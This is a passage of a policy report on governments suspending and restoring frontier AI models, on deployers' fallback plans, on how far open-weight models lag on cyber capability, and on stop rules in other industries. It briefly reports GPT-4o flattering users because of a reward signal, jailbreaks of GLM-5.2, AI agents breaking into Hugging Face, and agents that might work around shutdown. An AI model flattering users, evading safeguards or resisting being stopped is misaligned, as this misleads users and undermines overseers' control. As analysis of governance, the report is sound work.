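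The most important preparation is to test a second model. Kim had started on this when the order came. He already expected to lose Fable 5 about eight days later, and had a ten-day plan to make his project work without it. Fable 5 would first write the project's documentation and a set of test questions with answers. Kim would then give a fresh session of Opus 4.8 only the code and the documentation, and see whether it could answer the questions correctly without coaching. He was about a day into the plan when Fable 5 went offline.

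His method works for other deployers too. A company can collect a few hundred real tasks with answers its staff have approved, and run them on both models whenever either one changes. It should keep these tests on its own systems, along with its prompts and the documents the model needs, because anything stored only in a developer's console is hard to move. It should also expect to rewrite some prompts, since those tuned to one model can work badly with another.

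A second model from the same developer is the easiest backup to install, and in June it was enough. It wouldn't help if the developer failed or a government restricted all of the developer's products. A model from another company covers more risks, but it takes more work to maintain and needs a legal check first. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check whether customer commitments, limits on data handling or sector rules require a review before they switch, and to record when they suspended the old model and what replaced it.

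The deployer then has to decide what the replacement may do. Suppose an insurer uses Fable 5 to draft letters, assess claims and correct its own software. Opus 4.8 might take over the letters immediately, while staff assess the claims and the software corrections stop until someone has tested them. Switching automatically without such a plan can be worse than an outage, because a weaker model may keep making decisions that nobody has approved it to make. Kim first took control and stopped the timers, rather than trying to get everything running again. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, similarly advises companies to limit what their AI systems may do and to have a way to suspend any that act autonomously.

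### What a contract can promise

A contract can't make a developer disobey the government. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that most agreements with AI providers already contain broad clauses that let the provider suspend service to comply with regulations. A customer might therefore have no claim for its losses even if a withdrawal stops its business.

A deployer with some bargaining power can still negotiate over what happens next:

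- **Notice:** the developer tells customers as soon as it learns of a restriction, with the order's text if the law allows, and warns them again before access returns.
- **Money:** the customer stops paying for the missing model immediately, gets back any unused prepayment, and can leave without a penalty if the suspension lasts longer than, say, 14 days.
- **Substitution:** the developer doesn't send requests to a different model unless the customer has agreed to it in advance, and states the price.
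- **Records:** the customer can still download its prompts, logs and other data while the model is offline.
- **Government orders:** the developer asks for permission to serve the customer where a licence is available, and restores access on the old terms afterwards.

Small customers normally have to accept a developer's standard terms, but they can avoid long prepayments and promise their own clients no more than the developer promises them. A software company that guarantees uninterrupted service when its supplier guarantees nothing carries the whole risk itself. Banks and hospitals may have less choice about whether to prepare for losing a model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya expects regulators who enforce resilience rules to ask about dependence on a single foreign AI provider.

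### When is a standby model worth the money?

Suppose a company loses $20,000 for each working day without its AI model, mostly in overtime and late deliveries. A tested standby model would save it $16,000 a day. The company would still lose $4,000 a day because the standby is slower and makes more mistakes.

That saving stops growing once an unprepared company has adapted to another model, which it would start doing on the first morning. If adapting took five working days, the standby would save 5 × $16,000 = $80,000, whether the withdrawal lasted one week or three. If testing and maintaining the standby costs $24,000 a year, which is 30% of $80,000, it pays for itself, counting withdrawals alone, only when the company expects more than a 30% chance of one each year. Many companies would reasonably estimate a lower chance.

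A standby also saves money during ordinary faults. On 30 July, Fable 5 became unreliable in Copilot for a little over an hour because of a problem at the model's provider, and GitHub advised users to choose another model, according to the outage tracker Pingoru (2026). If the imaginary company has ten hours of such faults a year, equal to one ten-hour working day, the standby saves another $16,000. Savings from withdrawals then need to cover only the remaining $8,000 of its cost, so the break-even chance of a withdrawal falls to 10%.

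| Assumption | Yearly cost left to justify | Chance of a withdrawal at which the standby breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals only | $24,000 | 30% |
| Withdrawals and ten hours of ordinary faults | $8,000 | 10% |

Most of the expense of keeping a second model on standby comes from testing it. The model's price matters little. Rambler reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much per unit of text as Opus 4.8, so falling back to Opus 4.8 would have cut the bill. A company that uses AI only for convenience can skip the standby, but one whose failure could injure people shouldn't decide based on cost.

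### Users as evidence: the two GPT-4o reversals

Users also notice problems that a developer's tests miss. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it flattering them and praising plainly bad ideas. OpenAI's tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. A few of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after launch and began rolling back to the earlier version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

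Rolling back the update was technically easy because OpenAI still had the old version and could restore it under the same name. It also caused little social disruption, because the update was only days old and few people had become attached to it. The episode also shows the limits of user feedback. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Users rated individual answers highly but disliked the overall result, so their detailed complaints were better evidence than their ratings.

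On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without advance notice. Many users protested. Some had built working routines around the old model, and others described it as a companion whose personality they missed. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman said paying subscribers would be able to choose it again. It returned over the following days, but not for free users.

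OpenAI could again bring the model back easily, because it had never stopped offering it through the API. This time the removal caused the social harm. A newer model with better test scores did not replace what these users valued, and OpenAI had apparently not anticipated how much they would mind. The protests showed that the company should have given notice, but they didn't prove that GPT-4o was good for these users. The people who complain loudest aren't a representative sample, and attachment to a flattering chatbot may be a reason for concern.

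In both cases OpenAI had made the decision and could reverse it without asking anyone. Anthropic had the same control over its extension in July 2026. Users had less leverage over the June order, because Anthropic already agreed with them and the Commerce Department didn't depend on their subscriptions.

### Should deployers have the last word?

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, proposes that the provider, or some other authority above the deployer, decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and that the deployer decide whether the model may take a particular action in its business. Wang gives the deployer this second decision because it knows the local facts and has to answer for the consequences. If an AI agent wants to send a confidential file to an outside law firm, the provider can't know whether the firm is approved, whether the account is a personal one or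 whether the client has agreed. The same applies to a change in a payment system or a contractor's request for special access.

In Wang's design, Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, the deployer keeps one record for each important action. Its software checks whether the action is allowed, opens the record, notes the assumptions behind the action, gets any necessary approval and records the outcome. The record belongs to the deployer and doesn't depend on which model did the work. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. He also finds that guidance in the United States, Singapore and Japan already places much of the responsibility on organisations that use AI, while the EU's rules emphasise the provider's responsibility more.

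Wang considers several objections, including that providers may see dangerous abilities that a deployer can't and that deployers vary greatly in competence. He accepts both as reasons for strong controls on release and minimum standards for everyone, but not for letting a provider approve a bank's transfers. He also concedes that his paper is closer to his preferred design than to its alternatives, which could bias the comparison. His argument is convincing for ordinary decisions, since no developer could sensibly judge them.

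Wang doesn't discuss sudden withdrawal, which is a harder case. A company might approve an agent to replace all the passwords that connect its systems, and the model might go offline after changing half of them. Some systems could then no longer reach each other. The withdrawal is a release decision, which Wang assigns to someone else, but it would leave the company in a state that nobody there had approved. For cases where both kinds of risk matter, Wang proposes dual control, in which the provider and the deployer each have a say. But the power to refuse wouldn't let the deployer keep the model running.

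Wang's records would still help staff see which passwords the agent had changed and who had approved the job, so they could finish it by hand or with another model. Kim had to work out a similar handover during the incident. Wang's design thus makes it easier for a deployer to continue its work, but doesn't give it any power over access to the model.

Even if extended to withdrawals, his principle gives deployers only a weak claim to a vote, because they bear only some of the consequences. If a model helps criminals break into a hospital, the patients suffer, and a software company that wants to keep its coding assistant won't take that fully into account. Deployers have a much stronger claim to a short warning whenever the danger allows one. Even two hours would have let the imaginary company finish changing its passwords or put the old ones back.

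## Can release controls work when open-weight and foreign models are close behind?

Companies and attackers that lose access to a hosted model can switch to an open-weight one. On 16 June 2026, four days after the US government forced Fable 5 offline, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 matched models like Opus 4.8 at agentic work, while officials were still debating how to release Anthropic's models. If people can download or buy a similar capability elsewhere, delaying or withdrawing one hosted model hurts its users while protecting hardly anyone.

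GLM-5.2 was further behind the leading models than the first reports suggested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on a private software engineering test. On ExploitBench it scored 21, against 38 for Opus 4.8 and 57 for Mythos Preview, so it could not have replaced a Mythos-class model for an attacker who wanted the most difficult exploits. Anthropic itself said that weaker models were good enough for the simpler flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5. Withdrawing a leading model can therefore hold back the hardest attacks until an open model catches up, but it does not affect the easy ones.

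### How long is the lag?

Researchers usually measure the lag of an open-weight model as the time between its release and the earlier release of a closed model with about the same score. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. On 29 May they put the average lag since January at four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found in October 2025.

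The figure is rough for any single model. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, just below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier. But its margin of error runs from about 148 to 159. The low end is below the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the high end is almost level with that of GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6.

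*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AISI published in July, covers only cyberattack skills. It compares the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking weak encryption. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

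AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than a seven-month-old model that had not been the best of its time, so its lag on this test was longer than the overall estimate. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

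Later estimates of the lag differ. On 16 October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, was 6-7 months behind. Raschka (2026) compared broader scores on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

Cyber skills do not always lag more than general ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber ability, where it matched a closed model from February 2026, than in overall ability, where it matched one from December 2025. According to Digital Today, CAISI also put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind in general ability, a much longer lag than Epoch's average for open models.

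A general index and a cyber test can give different results because they contain different tasks. Many general tests are now too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but their ExploitBench scores were far apart. Developers may also tune their models for well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones.

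Sudden jumps in capability also matter. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, showed some of the largest increases in cyber capability that AISI had ever measured. GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from before that jump, and AISI warned that this result did not predict when an open model would match the newer ones. Barry found a longer lag, which could mean that open models were taking longer to make this jump, although he used a different test.

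### The head start in days

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act. Suppose an open equivalent will arrive 120 days after a closed model is ready. If trusted partners get the closed model immediately, they have 120 days to find and fix their vulnerabilities. If the government first uses all 30 days of its review, they have 90. Government teams that defend their own networks might still have the full 120 days, because they could use the model during the review.

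This assumes that the review doesn't delay imitators. But a company can't start distilling a closed model until it can get the model's answers. The partners therefore lose 30 days minus however long the review delays the open equivalent. They have 105 days if the delay is 15 days, and still have 120 if it is the full 30.

| Arrival of the open equivalent without a review | Head start with access on day 0 | After a 30-day review, imitators not slowed | After a 30-day review, imitators slowed by 15 days |
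|---|---|---|---|
| Day 93, as in Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 63 days | 78 days |
| Day 120 | 120 days | 90 days | 105 days |
| Day 195, the middle of Barry's cyber range | 195 days | 165 days | 180 days |

Some evidence suggests that imitators depend on access to the models they copy. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the Beijing developer Moonshot AI of distilling Fable 5 to improve its Kimi K3 model, which did well on general tests but much worse on cyber ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the cyber results were worse because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced help with attacks, so a company copying Claude's answers would collect very little of it. If so, safeguards against attackers also slow imitators.

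This is only a possible explanation. Fable 5 had been on public sale for about 18 days in total when K3 launched, which left little time to train on its answers. Moonshot could have used older Claude models, though, and it may also have put less effort into cyber skills. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation well, since CAISI found it closer to the frontier in cyber than overall.

The example also assumes that attackers can't use the closed model before day 120. A leak, a jailbreak, or a hostile state with its own strong model would shorten the head start. A review that finds a weak safeguard could prevent some of this, a benefit the table doesn't count.

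Defenders must also make good use of the time. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April after it got Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. At that rate, a 30-day wait would have postponed more than a year's worth of ordinary fixes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and the company's improved methods for using them, so early access doesn't explain the whole increase.

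According to a summary in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a study found that 13 large Glasswing partners disclosed about 120% more flaws than a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms would predict. The gain was only about 40% in a comparison with 26 large firms outside China. The smaller figure is probably more accurate because those firms are more like the partners. The study counts flaws that firms found and disclosed, so it doesn't measure how many attacks they prevented.

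### Why the US framework leaves open models out

The framework the White House finished in August covers only closed models. Axios' sources said it also makes clear that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The government has not published its reasons.

One likely reason is that a review can't hold back weights that are already public, and American officials can't make a Chinese company wait. Neither point explains why the framework exempts American open-weight developers before they publish. Amazon, Google and OpenAI have all released open-weight models, and officials could request early access to these as easily as they do to closed models. Because nobody can recall published weights, an early review would be more useful for an open model than for a hosted one. The exemption may do little harm while American open models remain months behind the frontier, but it would matter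 more if one caught up.

The exemption lets open-weight developers avoid a delay that closed developers risk, so a company whose model is close to the threshold could publish its weights to escape review. The leading developers are unlikely to do this because they make their money by selling access. A smaller company that hasn't yet decided how to release its model has less to lose.

Customers also have reasons to choose open models. AISI lists as a benefit that a provider can't change or withdraw them, which will appeal to anyone who lost Fable 5 mid-project. Cost matters at least as much. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the financial company Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models.

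Closed developers also have a reason to want restrictions on these competitors. After K3's launch, Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, wrote that the administration's best move would be to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026) describes his example of a Federal Reserve bulletin warning of possible backdoors, which would scare banks away without a ban. Ball later said this was a prediction, not a recommendation. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open competition.

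The same companies can use open competitors to argue against being regulated. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* cites a Bloomberg columnist who thought China's progress could be a "gift" to American AI firms for this reason. A developer might reasonably make either argument, but officials should expect both from companies that would profit if officials accepted them.

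### What can still be done about an open model

An open-weight developer can stage its release until it publishes the weights. Moonshot first offered K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and promised the weights by the 27th. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough to find some problems and warn defenders, but rarely enough to repair widely used software.

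After a model's weights are published, hosting companies have some control over its use. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at one byte each the file takes up 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot itself ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions within days. Many customers will therefore use K3 through a host, which can screen requests, close suspicious accounts or decline to offer the model. A well-funded criminal group can avoid these controls by renting machines and running its own copy. That costs less with a smaller model such as GLM-5.3 Flash, which has about a ninth of K3's parameters.

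Governments can test a model and publish what they find. Four days before K3's weights were due, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* warned that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits or attacks. Defenders can learn from such a warning what to prepare for. But the warning has to be based on published tests, or customers can't distinguish it from the kind of bulletin Ball described.

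Faster patching protects against attacks made with any model, open or closed. But a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from 29 October in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can respond by delivering fixes to users sooner after publishing them.

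Security teams already have more work than they can easily handle. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun calling "Black October". Lambert saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, but expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

Police and security companies can still act against people who misuse a model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Investigators can watch those forums, seize servers and prosecute attackers, whichever model they used. But these measures often come after the damage is done, and many attackers live in countries that won't extradite them.

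Open weights also help defenders who are not on any list of trusted partners. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in its defence. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls his claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

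### Kimi K3 and the argument about America's lead

K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of web-page coding, at a lower price. On 17 July, the day after K3's launch, Sacks called this "concerning" and blamed American policy, including bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He favoured "permissionless innovation" with measures targeted at particular risks.

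In June, Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In his view, controls on American models drive customers to foreign competitors that don't face the same delays. A customer who switches to a Chinese model during a delay may not come back, and American officials have even less influence over that model.

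K3 is weak evidence that regulation narrowed the gap. Moonshot launched it only six weeks after Trump signed the executive order, and AISI's figures show that the cyber gap was shrinking before the order. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus accepts that China is closing the gap but denies that overregulation is the reason. China also checks models before launch, though mainly for political content.

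Sacks has a better argument about the future. A 30-day review would use up a quarter of a four-month lead in what customers can buy. Reviewing every model would still shorten the lead by only 30 days in total, because a developer can work on the next model during the review. But the developer would lose a month of revenue and user feedback on each model, which could slow its later work.

A lead in the market is also different from a lead in cyberattack capability. On 20 July, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States to "weeks". Three days later, UK AISI and CAISI published their test results. K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In the 32-step attack on a simulated network, K3 reached step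 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could already threaten small, poorly defended companies. The American models ran without some of their usual safeguards, so the comparison measures their capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

Those results support a few months of protected access for a model's strongest cyber functions, but not a delay to its other functions. Clark (2026) warns in *Import AI 465* that the gap between controllable models and openly available ones is shrinking. He co-founded Anthropic, which benefits from that concern, but AISI's measurements support his warning. In September, OpenAI released Astra but limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group, which offered a way to keep the head start while losing fewer customers.

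Even that narrower restriction may not protect much for long. In a later test by the evaluation company Vals, reported by Mediafax, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of its objectives in simulated break-ins, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download achieved 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so an attacker could make several times as many attempts with DeepSeek's on the same budget.

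## What do past AI incidents and other industries show about stopping and restarting?

Developers and governments have rarely had to take a widely used AI model offline and bring it back. Regulators of railways, chemical plants, aircraft and medicines have handled similar decisions for decades. *The Law of Stop*, by Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, draws on several such industries to argue that "kill switch" is misleading, because a switch achieves little if nobody knows who may press it or on what evidence.

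### Four questions about any stop

Perez asks four questions about every system that may have to stop: what people can technically interrupt, who may order the interruption, what evidence justifies the order, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

People can fail to use a stop button even when anyone present may press it and the danger is visible without any expertise. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the escalator's stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, though one quick rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked.

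A chemical plant is harder to stop because a sudden halt can cause an explosion or toxic leak, so trained operators have to shut it down in a set order. The worker who notices the danger may also lack the authority to act. After a refinery fire in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the right to recommend a shutdown and gave the operator in charge of the unit the right to order one.

Stopping a train affects the trains behind it, and a stopped train can still be dangerous. In July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic with too few hand brakes applied. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut down the engine that kept the air brakes working. The train rolled into the town, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. Regulators in Canada and the United States responded with new rules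 on securing parked trains.

A chatbot that only answers questions is fairly similar to the escalator, since its developer can usually cut it off suddenly without causing an accident. An AI agent is more like the chemical plant or the railway. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to other services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control them. If the developer stops the model, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the deployer shuts down the program, the model stays available to everyone else. Unlike a train, a capable agent might also work around an attempt to stop it.

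Anthropic could cut off access to Fable 5, so the technical question was the easiest part of the dispute. A better off switch would not have resolved the dispute, because the company and the government disagreed about who should decide, whether a narrow bypass was sufficient evidence, and whose tests to believe. Perez considers the last disagreement the central one.

### What stopped harmful AI systems

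Perez also studied what happened when AI systems caused harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that a non-profit maintains. Its May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents, going back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system and what could have stopped it. Both models used the same reports and rules. He excluded 187 of these incidents because AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

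In 972 of these incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, an organisation usually stopped it. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and automatic technical cutoffs stopped the remaining 32.

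Of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez counts 340 in which someone had the means to stop the system and didn't use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something it required did not exist. Perez divides these into cases that lacked legal or institutional authority and cases that lacked the technology.

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share lacking authority |
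|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

American courts kept using COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, after critics had documented its errors and racial bias, because no institution had the job of suspending it. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the obstacle was technical. The car's cameras did not distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky, and no system yet existed that could have recognised the danger in time.

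Agentic systems also mostly lacked a technical means of stopping them, in 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was possible but absent. However, 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. These cases are therefore weak evidence about hosted models, whose developers can at least stop them from producing more output.

### How far to trust the figures

The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of the incidents, but agreed on what could have stopped it in only 60%. Perez settled some disagreements himself and the rest by written rules. Where no rule applied, he chose the answer less favourable to his thesis. Choosing the other answer would have raised the share of incidents without a stop to about 86%. He registered the procedure publicly before applying it to the whole collection, though he had already seen the models' disagreements on 200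 incidents.

Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 incidents the models had agreed on and changed the classification in five. He had picked difficult and serious cases, so the error rate for the whole study is probably lower, but nobody has measured it.

The finding that authority is usually missing depends heavily on one rule. Perez instructed the models to count harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. He reasons that victims mainly lack a law that would make platforms remove the content, including across borders. But he accepts that platforms can't reliably screen out such content in advance, so one could call the gap technical. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If those 249 counted as technical gaps, the share lacking authority would fall from 80% to about 41%. Perez's own test reclassifies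 only the 78 cases that the rule settled after the models disagreed, which lowers the share to 68%. The result for physical harm depends much less on this rule.

The definition of a stop also matters. When a security robot ran into a child in a shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days. The study doesn't count this as a stop, because the harm was already complete. Yet it counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 as a stop, although one of the cars had already killed a pedestrian. It is unclear why the two cases should differ. The study also defines a possible stop broadly. It classifies none of the 1,213 incidents as impossible to stop, even where the technology needed to stop them had not been invented.

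The database contains only reported incidents, so it probably misses cases where a company quietly stopped a system before it hurt anyone. The true share of dangerous systems that are stopped may therefore be higher than 20%. The May version also predates the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the break-in at Hugging Face, and only two of its incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. For these reasons, the study is better evidence about everyday AI products than about frontier models.

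### Few rules for stopping and almost none for restarting

The 40 instruments that Perez surveyed include technical standards and company policies as well as laws. The seven with binding stopping requirements are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots that largely overlap. Counting those as one instrument gives seven out of 28, so binding stopping requirements are slightly more common than seven out of 40.

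The seven requirements differ widely. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer or provider to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or health, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam's authorities can require the suspension, recall or reassessment of a system after a serious incident. California's law requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Only the EU's recall power applies to the general-purpose model underneath such systems.

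The survey leaves out laws that weren't written for AI, such as those the US government used to force Fable 5 offline and Italy used to block ChatGPT. Governments therefore have more power to stop a model than the survey suggests, but the lawmakers who wrote those laws never considered what evidence should count against a model.

None of the 40 instruments specifies who may allow a system to return or what evidence that person would need first. The AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state" but doesn't define that state. China's 2026 rules on humanlike chatbots require a provider that stops its service because of a major security threat to keep the relevant records. Those records could help investigators find the cause, but the rules don't cover how to use them when deciding whether to restart. A developer whose model is offline has to negotiate its return,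 as Anthropic did, and can't know in advance how much evidence will be enough.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a much more developed process for returning products to service. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so flight-control software repeatedly pushed it down. The crashes killed 346 people, as EASA (2020), the EU's aviation regulator, noted when proposing conditions for the aircraft's return.

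China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. EASA followed on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March, the last of the main regulators to do so, according to Perez. The FAA's order took effect immediately, though aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The agency acted on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause.

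Boeing and the airlines had to fix the 737 MAX before it could return to service. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency on 17 November 2020 approved Boeing's instructions to airlines for modifying their aircraft. The next day it set minimum pilot training, issued an airworthiness directive (a binding order to owners to make specified corrections) and lifted the grounding. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) still required the corrections before each existing aircraft's next flight, along with maintenance and pilot training. The FAA also had to approve each US airline's revised training programme, as AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020) reported. American Airlines carried passengers on the MAX again on 29 December, according to Law360's *Aviation Watch*, more than 21 months after the grounding.

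EASA did its own review of the MAX, with about 20 of its experts working on it over roughly 20 months. It opened its draft conditions to public comment for 28 days. It cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA and after Brazil and Canada, and issued its own directive instead of adopting the American one (EASA, 2021). Engineering News (2021) reported that EASA and the FAA required the same physical changes but had different rules for pilots. EASA explicitly let pilots silence the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, if it went off by mistake. It also temporarily barred the use of the autopilot for certain high-precision landings.

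EASA's separate review mattered because the FAA had certified the original design. Flying (2020) reported that victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader still criticised the FAA's review and the agency's alleged closeness to Boeing. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, stressed that his agency had worked fully independently of both the FAA and Boeing, according to AIAA's *EASA Clears Return of 737 MAX* (2021). Engineering News' *Boeing 737 MAX cleared to return to service by European aviation regulators* describes a less demanding approach in Britain, where the regulator reviewed EASA's technical work and took part in simulator tests.

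Governments could apply much of this to a hosted model. A regulator could stop the model on early evidence, publish what the developer must correct, and have someone else check the correction. If it had access, a foreign government with few experts could review another government's tests, as Britain did. Officials checked Anthropic's fixes in June 2026 but published neither the conditions nor the results.

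The time it took to repair the MAX is a poor guide for AI, because mechanics had to modify each plane separately, whereas a developer can change a hosted model for every user within hours. Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023 over a driver-assistance feature is a closer comparison. Tesla sent the cars a software update and, as Perez notes, every car stayed on the road. But a developer can change a model just as quickly after officials have approved it, so an approval would have to specify which later changes need another review. If every change needed one, security fixes would have to wait too.

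It is also much harder to show that a model is safe than to show that an aircraft is. Aviation regulators have detailed design standards, and they knew which failure in the MAX had to be corrected, so they could test whether the new software still forced the nose down after a false sensor reading. The reported test of Anthropic's new classifier covered only the technique that Amazon had found. Regulators have no agreed measure of model safety comparable to accidents per million flights.

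An airliner has one main job, so a dangerous fault in its flight controls is a good reason to ground the whole aircraft. But a model may serve millions of different uses, most of them unrelated to the fault. Officials worried about cyberattacks could ask a developer to restrict only the model's strongest cyber functions, as OpenAI did with Astra, if the safeguards can separate those functions from the rest.

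### Medicines

Medicines regulators stage access before a product goes on sale. A company normally tests a new drug in three phases. In phase 1, it gives the drug to a few dozen people to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, it gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to gather early evidence of whether it works and what side effects it has. In phase 3, researchers usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. The regulator then weighs the drug's benefits against its risks for a particular disease.

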